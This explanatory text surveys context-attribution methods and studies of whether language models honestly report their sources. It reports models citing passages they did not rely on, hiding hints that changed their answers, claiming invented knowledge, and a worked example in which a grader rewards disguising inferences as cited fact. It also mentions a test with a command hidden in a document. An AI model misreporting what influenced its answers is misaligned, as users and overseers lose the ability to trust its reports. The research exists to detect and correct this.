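### Deleting random subsets

Leave-one-out needs one run for every passage. *ContextCite* usually treats each sentence of the documents as a separate passage, and the Wikipedia articles in one of its test sets had 166 sentences on average and 872 at most. The method reduces the number of runs by deleting many passages at once:

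1. Number the passages 1 to *d*, and draw a random list *v* of ones and zeros, where 1 means "keep this passage" and 0 means "delete it". Each passage has an even chance of staying.
2. Run the model on the passages that remain, and calculate the probability *f*(*v*) of the original sentence.
3. Convert that probability to log-odds.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 between 32 and 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the ones and zeros, and use its weights as the passages' scores.

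The linear model is

> logit(*f*(*v*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>d</sub>

where *b* is the predicted log-odds with no passages and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the predicted gain from including passage *j*. The program chooses *b* and the weights to minimize

> average of (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*<sub>d</sub>|)

The second term is a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant passages toward zero. Statisticians call this kind of regression LASSO. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the technique, explains that the penalty makes it possible to fit the regression with fewer runs than there are passages, because an answer usually depends on only a few of them. *ContextCite* checked this with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, counting a passage as relevant if deleting it changed the sentence's probability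 at least twofold. For 95% of sentences, at most 11 passages were relevant when the model summarized news articles, and at most 6 when it answered questions.

The Harwick example has only two passages, so a program can try all four combinations. Suppose that deleting both A and B leaves a probability of 0.045, or log-odds of about −3.06. Without the penalty, the fitted model is

> logit(*f*) = −3.06 + 0.12 × *v*<sub>A</sub> + 4.33 × *v*<sub>B</sub>

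With both sources present, the log-odds are 1.39, a probability of 0.80. With only A, they are −2.94, a probability of 0.05. The weights match the leave-one-out results because neither source's effect on the log-odds depends on whether the other is present.

There are two measures of how good such scores are. One deletes the *k* highest-scoring passages and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

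> top-*k* drop = ln P(answer | all passages) − ln P(answer | all passages except the top *k*)

The other test deletes passages at random, adds up the scores of those that remain, and checks whether a higher total goes with a more probable answer. ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, usually with 32 runs. The models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, date from 2024.

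*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* argues that both measures favor methods that predict the effect of removals, because the measures are based on removal. *ContextCite* includes a more independent test, in which the researchers knew the cause in advance. They hid a command in a document and kept the cases in which the model followed it. ContextCite ranked the hidden command as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. It did worse when the command changed only a detail of the answer, which is closer to the wrongly added details that a provenance label has to catch.

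### When two passages contain the same fact

Suppose the prompt also includes Source E, a site diary that records the March trial at Harwick. If a program deletes B, the model can still use E, and the probability falls only to 0.79. The same happens if the program deletes E. Leave-one-out then gives each source a score of 0.06, which makes both look unimportant, although deleting both would lower the probability to 0.05.

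Deleting random subsets partly solves this, because some runs delete both copies. If the program tries all four combinations, the best linear fit splits the credit, giving B and E a weight of about 2.2 each. But the fit is poor. With one copy missing, it predicts a probability of 0.57, when the actual figure is 0.79.

The weights also can't show whether two sources are interchangeable or both necessary. Suppose "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" follows from A and B together, and its probability is 0.80 with both sources and 0.05 otherwise. The best linear fit again gives each source a weight of about 2.2, the same as for the two copies. Leave-one-out scores do differ, at 4.3 for each necessary source and 0.06 for each copy. A developer who wants to test "inferred from A and B" should therefore delete each source alone and then both together, rather than rely on one set of scores.

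Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long reports, slides and papers. About a fifth of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as evidence. For financial reports, the figure was 14 of 26. An AI model did most of the annotation, and a human review of 60 questions suggested that it had missed some copies and that the true share was closer to a third.

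The researchers then tested three small open models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on sets of six pages that always included a copy of the needed fact. They covered the marked evidence with a gray box or, for the text-only model, a placeholder. Between 76% and 94% of the correct answers survived, but only 20% to 53% did when they covered every known instance of the fact. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, someone who deleted one passage would have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on the fact. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 to 32 answers for each model. Masking random lines of the same total area changed 3.7% to 10.1% of the answers, so a small change after a deletion may be noise.

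Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these inputs. The marked passage scored about a third as high as it did when no copy was present, and all the copies together scored about the same as a single passage without copies. A program that rejected low-scoring labels would therefore reject many correct ones. It would do better to find the copies and delete them together. When the researchers had a model find the copies, deleting them together had 78% of the effect of deleting all the copies that annotators had marked.

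Group deletion shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. If sources B and E both give the trial's location, no combination of deletions can show that the model took it from B. A label can avoid the problem by listing both.

### Running the model on the cited passages alone

Leave-one-out tests whether a source is necessary. A program can also test whether the cited passages are sufficient by deleting everything else, asking the question again, and checking whether the model gives an equivalent answer.

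In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) applied this test to the evidence that models cited for their own answers. They took 500 questions, each with its own document, from each of five datasets covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medicine. They asked each model which sentences had contributed to its answer, then asked the question again with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

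The paper's averages give failure rates of 35%, 26% and 47% for the named evidence, so a little over a third is a fairer summary than its figure of roughly half. The three models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. A failure may also mean that the model left out a sentence the others needed, such as one that shows what a pronoun refers to, rather than that it named irrelevant sentences.

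Lin and colleagues also built a program, BLIP, that finds sufficient evidence by trial. It ranks blocks of the document by relevance, keeps enough of them to reproduce the answer, and then removes sentences until removing any more would change the answer. The remaining evidence always reproduces the answer because the program keeps checking for this. On three of the datasets, that evidence averaged between 3% and 8% of the document.

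They also tested BLIP on questions about tables, for which they knew the correct rows. It found exactly those rows for at least 96% of the questions, while the three models named them exactly for 58% to 83%. This suggests that sufficiency is a good guide to the real evidence when the model has to look something up.

The test is a worse guide for other questions. If the task is to average the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone reproduces the answer, but it isn't the evidence for that answer. The paper also describes a question about the year an article appeared, where one of the passages that reproduced the answer was an entry in the article's reference list for a different paper from the same year. The ethics committee sentence shows a similar problem. A model that would write it with no sources will also write it when given Source B alone, so the test would count B as sufficient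 evidence for a claim that B doesn't contain.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* uses formulas that combine both tests and correct for what the model can do without sources. They compare the model's accuracy on a set of questions under four conditions:

> sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

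> necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

With the top three passages chosen by one method, TracLLM, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 1.00 for sufficiency and 0.44 for necessity. Those three passages alone improved accuracy as much as the full set did, but more than half of that gain remained when the researchers removed them. The other passages must have contained much of the same information.

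A developer can apply the same idea to a single sentence, such as "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial", labeled "inferred from A and B". Here are some patterns the test could produce, again with invented probabilities.

| What is happening | All sources | Without A | Without B | Only A and B | No sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs A and B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Source E repeats what B states | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
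| The label leaves out a third source that the model needs | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The model can write the sentence from memory | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the label is acceptable, though it could also mention E. In the third, it should list another source. In the fourth, the label describes a valid argument that the reader can check, but the test provides no evidence that the model used it to reach its conclusion.

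### Separating sources from memory

The fourth row is a problem for every method that removes text, because removing a passage doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this by training three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents, so that the researchers knew some of what the models had learned. They then wrote prompts for 1,987 questions. Each prompt contained three passages from the training documents and three from documents the models had never seen.

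The researchers scored the passages with four methods, including ContextCite, and labeled low-scoring passages as already known to the model and high-scoring ones as new. The best result was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. Training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest, even though the passages' text was the same.

This test is harsh because it marks a label as wrong whenever an unseen passage gets a low score, even if the score is low only because the answer didn't need the passage. The models may also have read the answer in a familiar passage rather than recalling it. The result shows that a low score alone can't justify the label "own knowledge", but attribution scores may still be useful.

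### Reading the model's internal state

Another approach is to look inside the model instead of changing its input. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict, in this case, whether the model is taking a fact from the prompt or recalling it from training.

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, needed examples for which they knew the right answer, so they created a dataset called AttriWiki. They chose names of people, places and other things from Wikipedia passages and asked each model about each name without showing it the passage. If the model could supply the name, they deleted it from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to read it. Each prompt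 ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and they recorded the model's activations as it completed the prompt. They collected 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The best probe reached a macro-F1 score of 0.96. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, so a probe can't score well by always choosing the more common one. Classifiers that saw the text of the prompts but not the activations scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed part of the answer but not most of it. The probes also worked on two other question sets without retraining.

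Real answers are harder to label because the fact is often in both the passage and the model's memory. In one test, Boer and colleagues asked questions the model could answer from memory and added an unrelated passage that contained the answer's exact words. A linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a slightly more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, not much better than guessing. In another test, where the model could answer from memory and the passage also gave the answer, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. Boer and colleagues take this as evidence of which source the models tend to use, but nobody knows the true source of those answers, so we can't tell whether the probe was right.

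An earlier probe, by Tighidet and colleagues (2024), used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. Boer and colleagues object that this confuses where a fact comes from with how the model settles a conflict. They also cite 2025 research which found that signals from the prompt and from training coexist in a model, and that the stronger one determines the answer without erasing the other. If so, "context" and "memory" are the ends of a scale, and a two-class probe assigns every answer to one end.

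Knowing the source can still help predict errors. When a model should have used its own knowledge but relied on an irrelevant passage, the error rate rose by up to 70%. When it should have used the passage but relied on memory, the rate rose by about 30%. A developer could use a probe to flag sentences labeled "paraphrased" that may come from memory. But the probes were trained on single names, and Boer and colleagues report that they struggle with text that has no clear name to examine. An inference such as "Dr. Okafor knew the risks of the March trial" is that kind of text.

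### Effects that pass through the answer itself

A source can influence a later sentence in an answer through an earlier one. Suppose the model writes "The March trial took place at the Harwick site. Dr. Okafor therefore approved it." The standard test for the second sentence deletes Source B but leaves the first sentence in place. Since the first sentence already gives the location, the second may be just as probable without Source B, which then gets a low score even though the conclusion depends on it.

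*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for counting only the direct influence of the prompt. Its method builds a graph that links the prompt to each part of the generated text, and each part to the ones after it, then adds up the influence along all the paths. Counting indirect influence matters most for inferences and for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning may repeat everything the model took from the sources. Running the model again from the beginning, as the sufficiency test does, also accounts for indirect influence. But the new answer may be worded differently, so a person or another model has to judge whether it is equivalent to the original.

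### What the tests cost

Each test needs a different amount of computation and a different kind of access to the model.

| Test | Cost for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per passage | Probabilities of tokens the developer supplies |
| *ContextCite* | 32 to 256 runs | Same |
| Exact Shapley values | One run per combination of passages (1,024 for ten passages) | Same |
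| Rerun on the cited passages | One short run, plus a comparison of the answers | The answer only |
| BLIP, which searches for sufficient evidence | About 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of answering the question | The answer only |
| Probe | Very little, after training on thousands of examples | The model's activations |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each passage its average effect over every order in which the passages could be added to the prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses them for retrieved documents and notes that calculating them exactly is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Like ContextCite, Shapley values divide the credit between two copies of a fact.

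Several methods reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by scoring groups of passages before individual ones and by using a smaller model in place of the original, with some loss of accuracy. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier runs to choose which passages to test next, and report up to 30% fewer runs for scores of similar or better quality. Their method also works with commercial models available only through an online service, if the service returns token probabilities.

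*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) avoids the extra runs. Each document has a short identifier. As the model writes, the method measures how strongly the model favors each identifier as a possible next token, then combines these values into a score for each statement. The method assumes that the model favors a document's identifier when it uses that document, which is a weaker basis for a causal claim than removing the document and seeing what changes.

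Even 32 runs per answer is a lot for a busy service. Sentences labeled "inferred" are the best ones to test, and three runs provide most of the information: one without the cited sources, one with only the cited sources, and one with no sources. Developers could use the methods that need more runs on a sample of answers to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

### Inferences that rest partly on memory

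None of these tests can confirm that an inference combines a source with the model's own knowledge. For example, the sentence "The March trial had an ethics committee's approval" should carry the label "inferred from B and own knowledge". The sentence becomes improbable if the program deletes Source B, but stays as probable as before if the program keeps only Source B. Source B is therefore necessary and sufficient, as it would be if the sentence were a paraphrase of B.

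The difference is the rule about ethics committees, which is stored in the model's weights, so a program can't delete it the way it deletes a passage. A probe with two classes doesn't help either, since the right answer is "both". The only sign of the missing premise is that Source B doesn't mention an ethics committee, which an entailment check may detect. The developer then has to conclude that the model supplied the premise, because no source did.

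That conclusion still doesn't identify the premise. The model may have relied on the rule that trials need approval, or it may have written the sentence because reports about trials often contain one like it. The tests can't establish which, even if the label states a premise. A label that states a premise is therefore best treated as an argument for the sentence. Whether it also accurately describes how the model reached the sentence depends on how well models can report on themselves.

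## Whether models report their own sources honestly

When a model labels its own sentence, the label can be false for three reasons.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | The model labels "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" *paraphrased* because it misjudges where paraphrase ends. | Clearer definitions, and checks against the text |
| Lack of access | The model writes the sentence about ethics committees from memory. It has no usable record of that, so it guesses *paraphrased from C*. | Tests of the cause, such as deleting C |
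| Rewarded misreport | The model's internal state does indicate that the sentence came from memory, but training has favored sentences with citations, so it writes *paraphrased from C*. | A different reward |

A reader would see the same false label in the last two rows. Only the rewarded misreport resembles dishonesty, and even that can arise without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever output scores well.

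No published study appears to test directly whether models label their own inferences as inferences when asked, though the closest work covers parts of the question. The models that Wei and colleagues tested did worst on inference labels, but a low score against a reference answer doesn't show which of the three causes was responsible. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) had models tag each claim in their answers by source, such as direct tool output, inference or an outside source. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of responses included the tags, but that doesn't show that the tags were right. Basu's benchmark also includes inferences disguised as facts. Basu wrote these into correct answers, so they test the checking program rather than whether models disguise inferences themselves.

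Classification error is the easiest cause to isolate because a model can make it on text it didn't write. GPT-4o made this kind of error when it mislabeled inferences in Zhu and colleagues' dataset, since it wasn't reporting on its own past processing and had nothing to gain by hiding an inference.

### Citations for answers the model already had

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that contains the word. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They looked for it in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to write answers with citations:

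1. The model answered real users' questions from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that didn't support it.
3. They asked the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random. The rate rose to 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but never cited, and to 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations, but that figure applies only to phrases planted in passages chosen for the test, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are false.

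The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The passage that really supported the phrase was usually still in the prompt, so the model may have read the answer there and then cited any passage with matching words. The test shows that a model can cite a passage for its wording instead of its content.

*OmniTrace* (2026) tested citations by hiding the cited material. It asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, audio and video, for a citation after each sentence. On documents, hiding passages chosen by the paper's own tracing method did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the same number of passages that the model had cited. On audio, 32 of the 120 responses that gave a time span repeated the example span from the instructions. Results varied by model, though, and for one of the other models, the seconds of video it cited mattered more than those the tracing method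 picked.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer might hope to find the true source of a sentence there. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, each paired with a document that gave a wrong answer. It tested eight models, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. In one setup, the model had answered before it saw the document. In the others, the prompt told it to use only the document or to rely on its own knowledge.

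In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under another, though its reasoning hardly changed. The two versions of the reasoning had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.82 when the model made the same decision both times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but then accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only once.

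This result is weaker evidence about source labels than it looks, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. A model would use those phrases to name its source. The remaining similarity mainly shows that the background facts stayed the same.

For a more direct result, Jeripity Venkata took the 2,763 responses that followed the document and counted how often the reasoning claimed independent knowledge of the wrong answer. The rate was 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick and between 3.6% and 6.2% for the other seven models. In one case, Llama supported the document by describing a village in Nebraska that doesn't exist. These rates are upper bounds, since about 40% of the cases the detection program flagged were false alarms. But probably more than half of the responses came from the prompt that told the model to use only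 the document, which gave it little reason to claim independent knowledge. The rate could be higher when a model chooses freely between its sources.

Other researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that used it mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models could use a hint without acknowledging it. *Lie to Me* extended the test by comparing models' reasoning with their visible answers. According to Jeripity Venkata, who cites its figures, twelve models acknowledged the hint 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and 28.6% of the time in their visible answers.

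The exact numbers depend on the grader. Two methods of judging the same reasoning in *Lie to Me* gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The gap between reasoning and answer is much larger than that difference, and it suggests that lack of access isn't the whole explanation, because in many cases the information appeared in the reasoning but not in the text the user reads. A model that mentions a hint hasn't necessarily identified it as the cause, though, since it may mention everything in its prompt.

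Reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and the same question with the places reversed. It answered "No" 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second, though the correct answer to one of them must be "Yes". Each chain of reasoning looked plausible on its own, but none mentioned that the order of the names might have affected the answer.

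### When a suggestion changed the answer

In *Did the Model Use That?*, the most direct test of current models, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven commercial models 1,708 questions, each with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They prompted the models to end each response with a line beginning "RELIED ON:" that named any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none" if the model had answered from its own knowledge.

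The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as *influential* if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had originally rejected the suggestion, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They left out the cases in between.

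| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of other suggestions that it correctly left out. A model that always wrote "none" would score 0.50, as would one that guessed.

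Newer models are no better at reporting what influenced their answers, though they have fewer influences to report because they follow wrong suggestions less often. A suggestion changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer in 126 cases, the fewest of the eleven models, compared with 897 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In most of those 126 cases, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had relied on nothing.

Models seem to make the opposite error with documents. In a smaller test with open models, Qwen3-8B never credited a user suggestion that influenced its answer, but it credited a web search result in 94% of the cases where the result mattered and 49% of the cases where it didn't. It also credited passages that hadn't affected its answer. Perhaps the model had learned that people usually cite search results but not a user's guesses. If so, the more likely false label in a system that answers from documents would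 be a citation to a passage the model didn't need.

The results also differ by model in ways that lack of access alone can't easily explain. When the system prompt contained a hidden answer key marked "for grading only", Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer. The model credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the key, but it influenced only 8 and 14 of their answers, respectively.

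### Evidence that self-reports carry information

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models produce reports about the source of their answers. Four open models read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?" and then had to choose "context" or "knowledge" as the source of the answer. With a document stating that the capital is Tokyo, a model answered "Tokyo" and reported "context". With a document about snow, it answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge".

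As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token, which later tokens can draw on. The researchers changed those stored results after the model answered and before it was asked about the answer's source. When they deleted the document's stored results or replaced them with another document's, the model's report never changed. When they copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run, with the same wording but a different document, the report matched the other run every time. So the models' reports depended on something left over from answering, not just on a comparison of the finished answer with the document.

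In the two smaller models, the researchers found a direction in those stored values that controlled the report. Shifting the values along it after the answer reversed nearly every report. In 51% to 85% of cases, shifting them while the model was answering made it use a different source from the one it was instructed to use. The state behind the report therefore has some connection to the choice of source.

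These rates come only from runs in which the model had already given the expected answer and report. In almost every condition, 92% to 100% of runs met that requirement, so the models did well on these simple questions. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that six Gemma 3 and Llama models attributed sources almost perfectly when asked immediately, though the pattern changed when they were asked later in a conversation.

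Researchers differ, however, on which report to expect when a document repeats something the model already knows. If the document states that the capital of France is Paris, Afendulev and colleagues expect the report "context". Zhou and colleagues would count that report as false, because the model would have answered "Paris" without the document. The stored state may record that a relevant document was present, whether or not the model needed it, but Afendulev and colleagues leave that question open. A developer should therefore tell readers what a source label means, and "a supplied source supports this" is a safer claim than "this came from the source".

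On the obscure questions, Jeripity Venkata found that models also rated their confidence higher when they had known the answer beforehand, but the relationship explained only about 2% of the variation.

### What graders reward

Developers often have a second model grade answers for *groundedness*, meaning how well the retrieved text supports them. Under one published grading prompt, the context should directly support each claim, and speculation and outside knowledge count as faults, except for basic facts such as 2 + 2 = 4. The grader must note anything that "extends beyond the context" or makes "logical leaps", and the prompt has no rule for inferences that are labeled as such.

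The prompt also lists valid inferences among the things to check for, so the deduction that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial might pass. The inference that Dr. Okafor knew the risks would probably fail, and the sentence about ethics committees would fail unless a source contained it. Labeling those sentences "inferred" or "own knowledge" wouldn't improve the score and could lower it by pointing the grader to the fault.

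Suppose developers train a model with this grader and with another that rewards useful answers. The user has asked whether Dr. Okafor knew the risks. An answer earns 1 point if the groundedness grader finds no fault and 0.8 points if it addresses the question. The grader catches the unsupported sentence 95% of the time if it has a label, and 60% of the time if the model states it as fact and cites A and B. (All these numbers are invented.)

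| What the model writes | Groundedness | Usefulness | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sentence out | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Labels it "inferred from A and B" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| States it as fact and cites A and B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The disguised inference scores highest and the honestly labeled one scores lowest. With the groundedness grader alone, omitting the sentence would score highest, so the training would teach the model to leave inferences out, and the honestly labeled inference would still score lowest.

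By this argument, such a grader would encourage omissions, but no experiment has shown that one caused the omissions in current models. Developers may use a groundedness prompt only to compare finished systems. That still creates a weaker pressure toward omission, because they will tend to keep whichever system scores higher.

The rubric in *CiteEval* avoids part of the problem by giving sentences from memory their own class instead of counting them as unsupported. But its class for retrieved passages includes both fully and partially supported sentences, so it wouldn't separate an inference from a paraphrase.

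### Training models to report what they relied on

Zhou and colleagues also trained open models to write more accurate "RELIED ON" lines, using a method called CREDIT. They collect a model's own answers, rerun the questions without the supplied information, and rewrite only the last line of each answer to match the result. If a search result changed the answer, they name it in the new line and add that the model wouldn't have given the answer without it. Otherwise they write "none". They then fine-tune the model on the corrected examples.

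For user suggestions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B, and to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all four trained models. The model's answers barely changed. A control model trained on the same lines, randomly shuffled among the examples, stayed at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Training a model to mention the suggestion in its hidden reasoning brought balanced accuracy to 0.74 for the reasoning but left it at 0.50 for the final answer.

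A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it does nearly as well on that headline measure. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless somebody has suggested it. The rule can only score 0.50 on the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion, but Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on them with training. Training can therefore make self-reports informative, which would be difficult if the model had no access at all to what influenced it. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model is introspecting, since it may partly infer its own behavior from the question and the suggestion.

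The trained model still made mistakes in about one response in six. In a sample of 50 cases where it failed to credit an influence, it presented the answer as its own knowledge in 32. When its reasoning included a draft of the last line, the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of responses, up from 2% before training.

Zhou and colleagues contrast their approach with one from OpenAI, where Joglekar and colleagues in 2025 trained models to write a separate "confession" after an answer, reporting their own failures. Separating the report could remove the incentive to hide an inference, provided that a truthful confession never lowers the answer's score. But Zhou and colleagues note that the confession work doesn't remove information to test whether the report names what influenced the answer. A confession also comes after the whole answer, while a reader needs the label beside the sentence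 it describes.

### What a reward for honest labels would need

A reward has to score the label separately from the sentence. If "inferred from A and B" is an accurate label, the groundedness grader shouldn't deduct points for the inference, though another grader can still judge whether the inference is good.

The reward also needs a way to check whether each label is true. For a label that describes a cause, this requires a causal test, such as the reruns in CREDIT. Cheah (2026) used such tests in a reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Cheah inserted random words or a user's opinion into prompts and rewarded explanations that disclosed the insertions that affected the model's output. Zhou and colleagues got no improvement from a similar reward, but they left out parts of Cheah's setup and drew no conclusion about the method.

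Both kinds of mistake have to cost something, or a model could score well by labeling every sentence "inferred". They needn't cost the same. Suppose a correct label earns 1 point, calling a paraphrase "inferred" costs *a* points, and calling an inference "paraphrased" costs *b* points. If the probability that the sentence is an inference is *p*, the label "inferred" has the higher expected score when

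> *p* − *a*(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*) − *bp*

which simplifies to

> *p* > (1 + *a*) ÷ (2 + *a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, the model does best to write "inferred" whenever that probability is above 20%, so the reward favors "inferred" in doubtful cases. If *b* were much higher, the model would label nearly everything "inferred".

Developers would have to repeat the causal tests as training proceeds, because training can change what a model relies on. After CREDIT training, wrong suggestions overturned one model's correct answers 40% of the time, down from 51%, so labels based on its earlier behavior would no longer have been accurate.

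The training examples also have to cover every kind of input the model will receive. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, it got worse at reporting other sources. In 63 of 75 cases where a tool's output had determined the answer, it wrote that it had relied on nothing.

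## Whether readers notice labels and check sources

Even an accurate label helps only readers who notice it. No published study appears to have measured whether readers notice provenance labels. Researchers have measured related behavior, such as how often people hover over citations, open sources or question an answer.

### How often people open sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 they made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on a source it cited. People also clicked ordinary search results less often on those pages (8% of visits, against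 15% on pages without an Overview).

The 1% figure is probably too low. The researchers collected the Overviews on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so the sources they recorded may differ from the ones people saw. They also counted only the first three links. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, people would click a cited source in only one visit in ten.

People might check more if their task were to judge the answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* describes a small test in which 12 undergraduates used the July 2025 versions of nine chat systems. The researchers asked them to evaluate each answer's accuracy and gave no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are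 too few to rank the systems, and hovers and clicks don't show what somebody read. Still, the rates were low given that these participants had more reason to check than most users do and all nine systems placed references in the text of their answers.

### Why people leave citations unopened

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people recruited from a university use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The participants thought aloud while they researched the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a visit to a city. Citations eased their worries about invented answers, and in most cases the mere presence of a citation convinced them that they didn't need to look further. One said they wouldn't open the website if the answer already told them what they needed.

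Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and trusted a cited page because it seemed to come from a health service, until the interviewer asked what the page was about. The page described a training course on talking to people in distress, which uses "thyme" as part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought the answer was right because it sounded logical, but then began to doubt it.

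The participants did say they would verify anything with real consequences, usually with a web search, though Copilot also draws on web searches for its answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere and inspecting sources. This is compatible with the low click rates, since somebody who checks one answer in thirty can truthfully say they check sometimes.

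A web search is a good way to check a sentence labeled "own knowledge". For an inference such as "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial", though, a search may find only the two premises the model used, or nothing if the sources are private. An interface should therefore make the source passages easy to find.

### Questioning the answer in the conversation

Asking the assistant about a claim is less work than opening a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs from two collections of real conversations, each made up of an AI answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model classified each of these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it (disputing or correcting it). Users checked or challenged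 the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

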